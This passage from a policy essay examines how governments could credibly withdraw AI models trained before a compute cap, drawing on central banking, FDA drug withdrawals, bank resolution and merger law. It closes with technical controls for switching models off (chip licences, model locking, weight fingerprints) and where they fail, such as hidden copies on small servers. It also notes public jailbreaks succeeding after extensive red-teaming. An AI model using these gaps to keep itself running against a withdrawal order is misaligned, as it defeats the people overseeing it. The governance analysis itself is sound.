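No ordinary law can stop a later legislature from changing the withdrawal date. The British Parliament can repeal anything an earlier Parliament passed, and the US Supreme Court recognised the same principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810. Voters who elect a new legislature expect it to be able to change the law. A constitution can require a bigger majority, but governments get round that too. Germany put a limit on public borrowing into its constitution in 2009. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament loosened it with the required two-thirds majority. It voted before the newly elected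 members took their seats because the parties in favour would not have had two-thirds of the seats in the new parliament.

*Fletcher* also held that a legislature can't simply cancel rights that people acquired under the old law, which is a reason to fix the withdrawal date early. A developer that trained its model when the law already set an end date never had a right to run it beyond that date, so it has a weaker complaint than one surprised by a new ban.

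A treaty makes the date harder to move because other countries have to agree. International law doesn't let a state use its own legislation to excuse a breach, so repealing the domestic law would leave the obligation in place. Most treaties also require notice before a state leaves, such as three months for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a year for the Paris climate agreement. But American courts follow a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty, and presidents have taken the United States out of treaties without a vote in Congress. A government would keep to the date mostly out of fear that, if it didn't, its rivals would keep their own models running too. If all the governments wanted a delay, they could agree on one, as the EU's governments did.

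### Making delay harder

The car standards lasted better than the TikTok deadline partly because inaction by officials would have stopped sales. A carmaker needed a certificate from the EPA before it could sell a new model, whereas the TikTok law relied on the attorney general to pursue offenders, so the app continued when the attorney general did not act. A rollback law could copy the certificate by giving each pre-cap model a permit that expires on a named day and that no one has the power to renew. It would also need to let others, such as state governments or competing developers, sue if the executive did not enforce the expiry, because a president could otherwise ignore an expired permit as easily as the TikTok deadline.

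The TikTok law was more effective because it threatened companies that had less to gain from breaking it. Apple and Google earned only a small part of their income from TikTok and could have owed enormous fines, so they kept it out of their app stores for weeks after the president had promised not to enforce the law. Cloud companies that host an AI model for someone else might be similarly careful. The threat would work less well against a developer with its own data centres, or a cloud company that had invested heavily in the developer.

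The EU's experience is a reason not to tie a deadline to rules nobody has written yet, because the missing standards gave everyone a defensible reason to wait. A rollback law could avoid this problem by listing the models it covers, or by using a training-compute threshold and a counting method that regulators had settled beforehand.

Some flexibility may still be worth having. Ruckelshaus gave up the 1975 date but got catalysts into California, and American law never went back to allowing cars without controls. A government under pressure to postpone a rollback could likewise end part of the use on schedule, for instance by barring new customers. But developers might then count on the exception, and even one 90-day extension, like the one in the TikTok law, would use up most of the four-month margin.

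These cases alone are a poor basis for estimating the chance of delay, because they are well known for having been fought over in court and in public. Some deadlines pass quietly, as the EU's first bans did in February 2025, and journalists and scholars have much less to write about them. Lee and colleagues cite the removal of ozone-damaging chemicals from aerosol cans as a success of this kind of regulation, but in that case the industry developed new propellants and pumps that were cheaper than the old ones. Developers deciding whether to race would look for deadlines that governments enforced when the replacement was worse, and those are harder to find.

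## Giving the decision to an independent body

A legislature that can't lock in a withdrawal date can still take the power to postpone it away from politicians, who have to face angry users, and give it to officials who care more about keeping the threat credible. Many governments have done this with interest rates, and the economic case for it comes from the problem of surprise inflation.

### The conservative central banker

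Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable prices, relative to employment, than the public does. In a 1986 talk, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff describes how the legislature treats such a banker. Once people have signed contracts that assume low inflation, the legislature sincerely wishes he would create a little more inflation, and complains when he refuses. But it reappoints him, because people expect less inflation when they know he will be in charge.

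But the country then responds less well to surprises. If it suddenly had to prepare for a war, for instance, some unexpected inflation would shrink the government's debts, but a banker who cared only about prices would refuse to allow it. Rogoff therefore concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

Svensson later found, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, that a central banker with ordinary values and a deliberately low inflation target can do better than Rogoff's conservative one, because the target lowers inflation without distorting the response to shocks. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, find that the banker's own values matter again when the temptation to inflate varies and nobody can write instructions for every case. The temptation to spare an AI model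 would also vary as its users multiply and evidence of harm comes in. A body in charge of rollback would probably need both a strict mandate and people inclined to follow it.

### A body that cares less about disruption

In the regulator's game, the model's benefit B was 10 and the disruption D from withdrawing it was 2. Suppose a rollback body counts only a fraction w of the disruption. It keeps the model if the net harm, H − B, is less than wD. When the harm H is 11, the net harm is 1, so an ordinary regulator, which counts all of the disruption, keeps the model, but a body that counts less than half of it withdraws the model. Developers who expect the withdrawal don't train the model, so the disruption never happens.

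When H is 8, the model is useful on balance, and even a body that ignored disruption would keep it. To deter developers from training this model, the body must also give harm more weight than the public does. If it ignored disruption and counted harm double, it would keep the model only when H was below 5, which is also the threshold below which the model is worth the race. The two thresholds match only because of the numbers chosen here. If B were 20, the model would be worth the race whenever H was below 15, but the same body would withdraw it whenever H was above 10.

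Surprises are as much a problem here as they are for the central banker. Suppose H is 11 and a pandemic makes the model essential to hospitals, so that D jumps from 2 to 20. A body that ignores disruption still withdraws the model, and society loses 20 instead of 1.

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) proposes that the government keep the power to dismiss the central banker but face a penalty for using it. Dismissal is then worthwhile only after an extreme shock, and the banker, knowing this, gives way first. Suppose a government would lose 10 by overruling the rollback body. It would leave the body alone in the original example, where sparing the model gains only 1, but would step in during the pandemic, where sparing it gains 19.

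Lohmann's shocks come from outside, whereas an AI developer can produce disruption by selling its model widely. In this example the developer is safe once D exceeds 11, so it has a definite target for growing "too big to ban". The power to overrule would therefore have to depend on events that developers can't cause, such as a pandemic, rather than on how many people would miss the model.

### What reputation can and can't do

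Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, ask whether a government's concern for its reputation can replace a legal rule. In each period, the government's cost is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit from a surprise. A government free to choose sets π at b/a. People see this coming, so there is no surprise, and the country bears a cost of b²/2a for nothing. A binding promise of zero inflation would reduce the cost to zero.

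But a government that people trusted to deliver zero inflation could gain b²/2a by breaking its word. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation. Afterwards people distrust the government for one period, which costs it the same amount. Because that loss comes later, the government counts it at only a fraction δ of its size. The loss is always smaller than the temptation, so nobody believes a promise of zero inflation. The lowest inflation rate that people will believe is

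π* = (b/a) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

If free choice leads to 10 percent inflation, a patient government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 can lower it to about 0.5 percent, while a less patient one with a δ of 0.5 can lower it only to 3.3 percent.

In the earlier rollback example, strictness meant a loss of 4 for the regulator and was worthwhile if it prevented two later races, in each of which the regulator would lose 3. Suppose those races would come at the next two reductions of the cap, and the regulator discounts losses by a factor of δ per reduction. It then values preventing the races at 3δ + 3δ², so it would carry out the threat only if δ was at least 0.76. A minister who expects to be out of office by the next reduction may have a lower δ than that. Rogoff suggests giving central bankers long terms, perhaps overlapping ones, to make them look further ahead, and the members of a rollback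 body could have the same.

A cap introduced only once offers no such reward, and scheduling several reductions may not help if everyone knows which is the last. At the last reduction, the regulator has no reputation to protect, so developers expect leniency. The regulator then has no reason to be strict at the second-to-last reduction either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier one. Barro and Gordon note that this need not happen if people are unsure what the policymaker wants.

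Rogoff suggests that promises may hold better when they are linked, so that breaking one damages trust in the others. A rollback threat might therefore be more believable from an agency already known for strictness in other work than from a new one. But the agency might not want to stake that reputation on a single unpopular decision.

### Can free officials be more credible than bound ones?

Cowen, Glazer and Zajc (2000), in *Credibility may require discretion, not rules*, argue that rules can damage credibility because they hide whether officials are strict or lenient. Both kinds behave identically under a binding rule, so nobody knows what to expect from them if the rule later lapses. An official who was free to be lenient and chose not to be has given people much better evidence of being strict.

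Suppose 40 percent of officials are strict, and that in each of two periods there is a 50 percent chance that a rule forces the official to withdraw pre-cap models. Developers put the chance of rollback in the first period at 70 percent. They race, because they would hold back only if they thought the chance was at least 86 percent, as in the earlier example. In the second period, they will hold back only if they have seen an official withdraw a model by choice. The chance of that is 20 percent, compared with 40 percent if officials were always free to choose.

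But in both versions, developers race in the first period. With a single cap there may be no second period, and the one decision that would show whether officials are strict or lenient comes too late to influence anyone. Cowen and colleagues also assume that officials show their true preferences the first time they are free to, whereas a lenient official might act strictly at first to mislead people. Their argument is more useful before the cap takes effect. A government could let the rollback body make smaller decisions then, such as suspending a model whose developer had broken a reporting rule, and developers could watch what it did.

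### Drugs sold before anyone has confirmed that they work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been making comparable decisions since 1992. Under accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug for a serious illness on indirect evidence, such as a change in a laboratory measurement that probably predicts a real benefit, but must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't complete it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval. The agency is less independent than a central bank, because the president can dismiss its commissioner, but its specialists have a much narrower job than a government does.

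In September 1996, the FDA gave accelerated approval to midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. On August 16, 2010, with the required studies still not properly done, the agency issued a notice proposing to withdraw the drug (Karst, 2010, *FDA Issues NOOH Proposing to Withdraw All Midodrine HCl Approvals*). DAIC's *FDA Proposes Withdrawal of Low Blood Pressure Drug* (2010) reports that this was the agency's first such notice for an accelerated approval.

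About 100,000 Americans had received prescriptions for midodrine the year before, according to AP's *FDA Backs Off Plan To Pull Blood Pressure Drug*, and the FDA soon said it would keep the drug available while the data was collected. The reversal came within about three weeks, since a letter from physicians' organisations, published by the American Society of Nephrology (2010), was already supporting it on September 8. Nine years later the drug was still on sale, and *Accelerated Approval* (2019), in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, noted that studies had still not confirmed its benefit.

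The original manufacturer, Shire, can't have had much money at stake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drug in limbo Catch 22 for FDA* (2011) reports that Shire said it was losing money on midodrine, because five other companies sold generic versions and Shire had to file the safety reports. A rollback body could therefore face strong resistance from users even if the developer had lost interest in its model.

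The FDA was firmer about Makena, a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth. It approved the drug in 2011, and in 2019 the confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA announced its final decision in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). It withdrew Makena and eight generic versions on April 6 (FDA, 2023).

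Makena had no proven substitute, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain why the FDA spared midodrine. The evidence about the two drugs differed. A trial had failed to find that Makena helped anyone, so in the regulator's game its benefit was close to zero and withdrawing it was the best choice at the time. The FDA threatened to withdraw midodrine, which patients and doctors valued, because its manufacturer had broken a condition of the approval. Midodrine is a much closer match for a pre-cap model, which would usually work very well but which its developer shouldn't have trained when it did.

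Withdrawals of accelerated approvals are fairly common. Troutman Pepper's *Accelerated Approval Process Is Not Without Risk* (2024) counts 41 among 315 approvals, or 13 percent. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025, finds that 14 percent had been withdrawn, 60 percent had been confirmed and 26 percent were still awaiting results. But the FDA has seldom had to order a withdrawal. Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures* counts only three drugs that the agency had ordered off the market by early 2024. In nearly all the other cases, the company itself gave up the approval.

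Drug companies have a reason to cooperate with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next product. An AI body could get similar leverage if it also licensed new training runs. The MIRI draft already requires approval for many runs below its cap, and a developer that wanted those approvals might be less willing to fight an order to withdraw an old model.

Companies have been less prompt with their trials. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that a government audit in 2022 found 104 drugs whose confirmatory trials were unfinished, 35 of them behind schedule. Congress changed the law later that year. The FDA can now require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and companies must report progress every 180 days. The law also set out a faster withdrawal procedure, with a meeting, a written appeal,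 public comments and, if the company wants one, an advisory committee.

The first drug to go through that procedure was Pepaxto, a blood cancer treatment, and the process took seven months. This was an easy case. Patients who took the drug in the trial had died about five months sooner than those on the comparison treatment, and hardly any patients had to change treatment because the manufacturer, Oncopeptides, had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021. Seven months was still too long for the earlier example, where a rollback threat was credible only if withdrawal took no more than four months, assuming the model stayed on sale throughout. The requirement to start trials early may matter more than the faster procedure, because the FDA imposes it before anyone depends on the drug and can enforce it by withholding approval.

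### Banks that governments promised not to rescue

Bank regulators have tried hard to make people believe an unpopular threat, that they will let large banks fail. Before 2008, investors thought governments would rescue the largest banks, so they lent to those banks at low interest rates, and the banks took more risk. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* argues that a legal ban on rescues can't solve this, because a legislature facing a financial collapse will repeal it. The article instead proposes making banks easier to let fail, by requiring them to hold more capital and giving the authorities a workable way to close or restructure a failing one.

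The United States adopted this approach in 2010. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, can now act as a resolution authority, taking over a large failing financial company, keeping its essential services running and making shareholders and lenders bear the losses. The largest banks must also write "living wills" explaining how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. Regulators can reject plans they don't find credible, and in April 2016 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest American banks.

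In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu measured whether investors took notice. The cost of insuring a bank's debt against default depends on how likely the bank is to become insolvent, how likely the government is to leave its lenders unprotected, and how much they would then lose. They estimated how close the biggest American banks were to insolvency, and compared what investors charged for the same risk of insolvency before and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Investors charged much more afterwards, which the economists interpret as a large fall in the expected chance of a rescue.

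This method is better at showing a change in the expected chance of rescue than its level. If the cost of insurance doubled while the risk of insolvency and the potential loss stayed the same, that chance might have fallen from 60 percent to 20 percent, or from 50 percent to zero. Some of the increase in cost could also have come from investors learning to distrust banks' accounts. The result is nevertheless encouraging for rollback because it suggests that new institutions can change what companies and investors expect. But an 80 percent chance that the authorities will carry out a threat, which would be a great improvement for banks, would not be enough to stop AI developers in the earlier example from racing.

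Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed within three days of each other in March 2023. Most of the money deposited in them was above the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance, but the authorities protected all of it. A 1991 law had tried to prevent this kind of leniency. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) explains that the law obliges supervisors to act once a bank's capital falls below fixed thresholds, where previously they could decide almost freely. The law also normally requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank. It allows an exception for threats to the whole system if the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary all agree, after consulting the president, and in 2023 they did so over a weekend.

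A week later, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, with large public guarantees. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but decided not to use it because they feared that doing so would set off a wider crisis. Holders of about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds lost their entire investment. Shareholders got 3 billion francs, and ordinary bondholders lost nothing.

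The American rescues don't directly contradict Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, because they studied much larger banks and the two rescued banks' bondholders did lose money. Credit Suisse, though outside their American sample, is harder to reconcile with a credible threat. It was a giant bank with a plan for its failure, yet its ordinary lenders escaped the losses that the new system was meant to impose on them.

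The Federal Reserve took part in the American rescues, even though it is one of the country's most independent public bodies, because preventing financial panic is part of its job. A rollback body with a similarly broad duty to protect the economy would have an equally good reason to spare a widely used AI model. Its independence would make withdrawal credible only if its mandate were narrower than a central bank's or withdrawal became less disruptive.

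### Who would decide in the AI proposals

The MIRI draft leaves the main decisions to governments. Scher and colleagues put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, while a technical body coordinates the restrictions and inspections. They want changes to the agreement to require only a few parties' consent, so that it can adapt quickly, and they expect that governments may adjust the compute thresholds after it takes effect. This flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes so fast, but the council is the opposite of Rogoff's central banker, because its members are the governments whose companies and voters would lose most from a rollback.

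Finke proposes a little more delegation. A cap would last five years, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The member states would have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a state could also leave on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest anyone has built out a frontier data centre.

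Finke requires the states' consent because some will worry about AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might be too lax or too strict for many of them. States that feared losing control might also refuse to join, or break the agreement later. The proposal covers loosening a cap, not existing models, but its time limit would affect them. Suppose a developer thinks a withdrawn model has a one-in-three chance of being legal again after five years, and would then be worth 12. That adds 4 to the model's residual value. In the earlier example, the residual value would rise from 1 to 5, which equals the cost of training, so even an immediate rollback would deter the developer only if it was certain.

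A body with real power over pre-cap models would need members whom governments couldn't easily replace. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve non-renewable eight-year terms. Rogoff thinks a candidate's career and past statements give some idea of how strict they will be. Choosing members for an AI body would be difficult because many people who understand large models have worked for the companies that train them, and many of the others have campaigned against them.

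Funding can also undermine independence. If the body depended on annual grants, a government could punish it for an unpopular order by cutting its budget. If it depended on fees from the models in use, every withdrawal would reduce its income. Member states could avoid both problems by funding it several years in advance.

Deciding who can overrule the body is harder. Rogoff takes seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil", which a government will push aside as soon as the two really disagree. He replies that changing the law takes time, and that people who gain from the bank's decision will use every procedure to slow its opponents down. Developers that had obeyed the cap would have the same motive to obstruct a law restoring their rivals' models.

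However, delay protects a central bank better than it would protect a rollback body. Surprise inflation has mostly short-lived effects, so a central bank that is safe from interference for only a year or two can change what people expect. A withdrawn model remains valuable for as long as the cap prevents developers from training better ones, and its developer can wait for a friendlier government. The founding treaty would have to make the body hard to overrule for as long as the cap lasts, for instance by requiring every member state to agree.

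### An exception for models shown to be safe

A rollback body should be able to spare a model that turns out to be safe and very useful. But as Rogoff warns, officials can abuse a vague exception, and a precise one can't cover events nobody imagined. An exception also weakens the threat for every developer that thinks it might qualify. If developers expected one in five applications for an exception to succeed, the chance of rollback would be at most 80 percent. In the earlier example, that is too low to deter even the developers whose applications would later fail.

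Restricting the exception to models trained before developers had any reason to expect a cap could limit this effect. The cut-off would have to be a past date, so that no developer could rush to meet it. People would disagree about when developers first had reason to expect a cap, but they could settle that once, before the body heard its first application.

For models trained later, the body should require more than proof that the model does more good than harm, because the model with H at 8 would pass that test. In that example, the benefit would have to exceed the harm by at least 5, which is the harm the race causes. The body should also disregard how many people use the model, or developers would try to qualify by selling it to more people.

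It is difficult to establish that a model is safe. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A developer would choose the tests most favourable to its model, so the rollback body would need to run its own tests and let outsiders attack the model.

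The body would also have to decide whether people could go on using the model during the review. The FDA left midodrine on the market for years while it waited for better data. If a pre-cap model had to stay switched off until its developer had proved the case for it, the developer would gain nothing by submitting a weak application or delaying a strong one. But if the model turned out to be safe, users would have gone without it unnecessarily.

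## Keeping a model removable until its fate is decided

Deciding what happens to a pre-cap model is hardest when many people already depend on it. Governments could restrict the model from the day of its release so that it stays easy to withdraw. American merger law changed in a similar way in 1976, after the authorities had spent decades trying to break up companies that had already merged.

### Breaking up companies after a merger

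The Clayton Act of 1914, which Congress strengthened in 1950, prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but for decades companies could merge without telling the government first. Baer (1996), then head of the Bureau of Competition at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recalled in a speech that companies often completed a merger before the authorities found out. The government challenged 167 mergers between 1956 and 1971, but it asked a court to preserve the status quo until the case was over in only 50 of them.

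His main example is El Paso Natural Gas, the only company supplying gas to California. When another pipeline company tried to sell gas there, El Paso bought that company. The government sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay", which took ten more years. El Paso made an estimated $10 million in each year it kept the company, so it had no reason to hurry.

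Elzinga's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (1967), which he followed with the article *The Antimerger Law* (1969), examined 39 cases that the government had won or settled. He judged each remedy by whether the acquired business had become independent again and could survive, and rated 6 successful, 4 sufficient, 8 deficient and 21 unsuccessful. On average, the break-up came five and a half years after the merger. When he also marked cases down for delay, only four still counted as successful or sufficient, and in three of those the authorities had stopped the merger before it was complete.

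Some of the failures resemble what could happen with AI models. In 1955 the magazine *Farm Journal* bought its main rival, *Country Gentleman*, largely for its list of subscribers. By the time the FTC ordered it to give up the list a year later, *Farm Journal* had won over most of those readers. An FTC official wrote that the company had "extracted all the juice from that fruit". Similarly, a developer that had used its pre-cap model to win customers and distil a smaller model would already have gained much of the model's value before being ordered to withdraw it.

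In another case, the chemical company Diamond Alkali bought a cement maker and closed its own cement plant, whose equipment went to Florida. When an official ordered the company to sell the acquired business, obeying would have left it with no cement plant. Customers who scrap their old systems after adopting a pre-cap model would create the same obstacle to a rollback.

Elzinga's standards were strict, but *Some Empirical Evidence on the Effectiveness of Antimerger Relief* (Kouliavtsev, 2003) reports that later studies of mergers from the 1960s and 1970s also found that most remedies failed. Kouliavtsev notes that current or former staff of the FTC and the Justice Department did all this research. Both agencies had wanted more power over mergers, so the classifications warrant some caution, though the length of the delays hardly does.

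### Making companies wait

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify both agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. If an agency asks for more information, a second waiting period begins only once the companies have supplied most of it. Delay, which used to benefit the companies, now holds up their deal. Baer contrasts El Paso with a 1995 case in which the gas company Questar tried to buy half of its only potential rival in Salt Lake City. The FTC decided to go to court, and the companies dropped the deal within months.

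Kouliavtsev finds that the agencies now seldom have to break up a completed merger, but they still accept weak settlements. He cites a review that classed 31 of 113 FTC settlements as compromises or otherwise problematic.

Most companies that report a merger lose little by waiting for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) describes a February 2026 court ruling that found that 92 percent of reported deals prompt no investigation or further questions. A waiting period for pre-cap models would be a much heavier burden, because the regulator would intend to withdraw nearly all of them. A developer might have to wait until the cap took effect and then lose the model anyway.

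If companies have completed a merger, an authority can order them to hold the two businesses separate until it decides whether to allow the deal. The European Commission first did this with Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines. In September 2020, Illumina agreed to pay $8 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. It completed the purchase in August 2021, while the Commission was still investigating.

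Two months later, the Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate. *Unprecedented European Commission Order to Unwind an Acquisition* (Greenfield, Louis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the order was meant to stop the two companies from integrating so far that a later break-up would achieve nothing. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022, fined Illumina €432 million for completing it without approval, and in October 2023 gave Illumina twelve months to unwind it. Until then, Illumina had to keep financing Grail so that it could survive alone.

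Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024 and kept a 14.5 percent stake. That was 34 months after the purchase, about half the average in Elzinga's sample. Pressure from American as well as European authorities led to the sale. The law firm Willkie (2024) notes that Illumina announced its plan to divest days after an American appeals court had backed the FTC's case against the merger.

In September 2024, the EU's highest court annulled the Commission's decisions to take up the case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Commission may not accept a merger case from national authorities that have no power to examine it themselves. Illumina had already given up Grail. A government planning to restrict pre-cap models should therefore settle its legal authority first. Mistakes would be easier to correct with a model than with a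 merger, however, because a developer that won in court could switch the model back on, provided someone had kept the weights.

Keeping Grail separate was also fairly cheap, since the company could go on developing its test. A model that nobody may use, by contrast, produces nothing, so a regulator would probably want to allow some use while keeping the model easy to remove.

### Rules for using a pre-cap model

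Four kinds of rule could keep a model removable until its fate is decided. They affect three quantities from the earlier examples: E, what the developer earns before a withdrawal; D, the disruption cost; and B, how much more the model is worth than the best permitted alternative.

**Limited release.** The regulator could limit total use of a pre-cap model. If developers were certain of rollback, cutting the model's earnings to a quarter would give the regulator sixteen months to act, instead of the four in the earlier example. If developers thought rollback only 90 percent likely, the regulator would have about five months instead of five weeks. But a developer restricted to a quarter of its customers would keep the ones who pay most, so the regulator might need to limit revenue as well as use. Limiting use also lowers D, because fewer people depend on the model, but everyone outside the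 limit has to do without it.

**Licences that expire.** The regulator could license a model for a few months at a time. Customers who knew the end date could write their contracts to fit it and keep their old systems working, which would lower D. E would fall only if the regulator let the licence lapse on time. If it renewed licences routinely, customers would come to treat them as permanent, and refusing a renewal would be as hard as ordering a withdrawal. The law would therefore have to limit the number of renewals. A drawback is that users would forgo projects that take longer than the licence term to pay off.

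The regulator could ban pre-cap models from uses where a sudden stop would be dangerous, such as running power grids or handling emergency calls. A small share of users can account for much of the disruption, as the Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude suggests, so the ban would reduce D a great deal and E only slightly. However, a better model may also do the most good in these uses. A hospital that could have saved lives with the model would have to use something weaker, or show that it could switch to another system within hours.

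Regulators could require a developer to have a permitted fallback model ready before it sells a pre-cap model, much as banks write living wills. The developer would test both models on the same tasks and regularly move a sample of customers to the fallback for a day. This would expose software that works with only one model and show whether there are enough chips to serve everyone. D would fall because customers could switch more easily. B would fall if the work produced a better permitted model than would otherwise exist. Users would give up little directly, but they would pay for the testing through higher prices.

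| Rule | E | D | B | What users forgo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited release | Lower | Lower | Unchanged | The model itself, for those outside the limit |
| Expiring licences | Lower if they lapse on time | Lower | Unchanged | Projects that need longer to pay off |
| Ban on critical uses | Slightly lower | Much lower | Lower only if the ban is permanent | Possibly the most valuable uses |
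| Tested fallback | Little change | Lower | Lower if the fallback improves | Money and chips spent on preparing it |

A developer that wants to make withdrawal harder will neglect the fallback. To prevent this, regulators could bar developers from adding customers until their fallbacks have passed the tests, just as merger rules bar companies from completing a deal until they have answered the agency's questions.

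Lowering D solves only part of the regulator's problem. In the original example, B was 10 and D was 2. Suppose a limited release reduces D to 0.5. If the expected harm H is 11, it exceeds the model's benefit by 1. That is now more than D, so the regulator withdraws the model. If H is 8, the model is useful on balance, and the regulator would rather release it to everyone.

A better fallback could change that decision. If it reduced B from 10 to 7, the regulator would also withdraw the model with H = 8, because its harm would exceed its benefit by 1. But the MIRI draft's limits on research would make it harder to improve the fallback.

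Limits on use can also be time-inconsistent, since a regulator may be tempted to relax them once the race is over. They are probably easier to keep than a promise to roll back a model, because people who never had the model don't have to reorganise their work. There is little evidence of how long a government could keep such limits in place, though, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks.

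### What it takes to switch a model off

A regulator can switch a model off by controlling every copy of the weights, or by controlling all the chips that could run it. If it has only partial control of each, it can use one to make up for gaps in the other.

A model is easiest to remove when its weights are only on the servers of its developer and a few cloud companies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 controls on running models by how close they are to practical use. Access controls and off-switches get the best of four ratings, because large AI providers already use them to suspend customers and deployments. This rating measures how ready the technology is when the provider cooperates. None of the 20 was rated adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to keep a model running. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements, although a second person re-rated seven of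 the controls and gave five of them the same rating.

For providers that don't cooperate, several researchers have proposed building the control into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) applies the same four ratings to 20 controls of this and related kinds. The table combines the two sets of ratings for the controls that matter most to a rollback.

| Control | Use in a rollback | Readiness in 2026 |
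| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension by the provider | Ends access to the model | Already in use |
| On-site inspection | Checks what a data centre is running | Ready |
| Billing and power records | Help to find large data centres | Ready |
| Proof from the chip of which model is running | Lets inspectors check without seeing users' data | Needs two to three years of engineering |
| Expiring chip licences and off-switches | Disable chips whose owner ignores an order | Need research and development |

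Ansari describes one design for an expiring chip licence, in which thousands of small circuits on the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A regulator can top up the allowances by sending a signed code. If no code arrives, the allowances run out and the circuits disable the chip. A milder version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough data centres, so governments that began now might wait up to eight years. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, think a simpler version could be ready within a year as an update to the built-in software of existing chips, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

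A licence that only counts operations applies equally to withdrawn and permitted models, so if the regulator refused to renew it, everything on the chips it covers would stop, including the fallback model. Such a licence would be more useful as a threat against a data centre operator who defied an order than as the normal way to retire a model.

Model locking is more selective. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that the model can run elsewhere only if an outside body supplies a key. They expect the technology to take one to five years to develop, and it would have to be in place before the training run. Locking wouldn't stop the developer from using the model internally.

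Inspectors would need to know which model a data centre is running. Software can already tell AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, according to Ansari's hardware study. That would help enforce the cap, but a withdrawn model and a permitted one may look much alike from the outside. Inspectors could instead compute a digital fingerprint of each weights file and compare it with a list of permitted models. Operators would have to explain any file that wasn't on the list. A list of withdrawn models would work less well, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint. However, companies often adapt models to their own needs, and with a list of permitted models they would have to register each adapted version.

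Some chips can also verify which software they are running, using a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't alter. Cloud companies already sell this feature for other purposes. Ansari found that none of the four large AI providers he studied offered it to customers using models through an API, but he attributes this to commercial decisions rather than a lack of technology.

### Copies that nobody can account for

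An inspector can watch a developer delete a withdrawn model, but that doesn't prove there is no copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Arms control offers limited help. Nuclear inspectors compare the material a country has produced with the material it can show them, and a shortfall suggests that some is hidden. This method can't reveal hidden copies of a model, because copying a file leaves no shortfall. Destroying a warship under the Washington treaty also removed it permanently, while other copies of a model may survive after one is deleted.

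A regulator could get better evidence of where a model's copies are if it started early. It could require developers to keep the weights of any very large model on a few registered machines that record every copy, and protect employees who report copies on unregistered machines. These records would not be conclusive, but they would be much harder to reconstruct after the model had spent a year on thousands of servers.

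Deletion isn't always desirable. It would stop a later government from restoring the model, and so remove any value the model retains because people hope it will be revived. But it would also make a mistaken withdrawal permanent and leave nothing to restore in an emergency. A compromise would be to keep a single encrypted copy and divide the key among several institutions, so that none of them could restore the model alone. This would work only if no other copies existed.

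Small-scale use may continue after a rollback, because a server with eight recent AI chips can run a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and is much easier to overlook than a large data centre. This hardly weakens rollback as a deterrent to a commercial race, since a developer can't recover its costs from a service it has to hide. But rollback is less effective at removing a dangerous capability, because a small group might do great harm with one remaining copy.

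Models with openly released weights are the extreme case, because no order can recall files that people have already downloaded. A government could still ban cloud companies from hosting the model and businesses from using it. Most hospitals and banks would obey, which would end much of the legal use. Private use would continue. Ansari's ratings for running models don't cover private use because they are based on commercial providers.

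### Threats that change how developers release models

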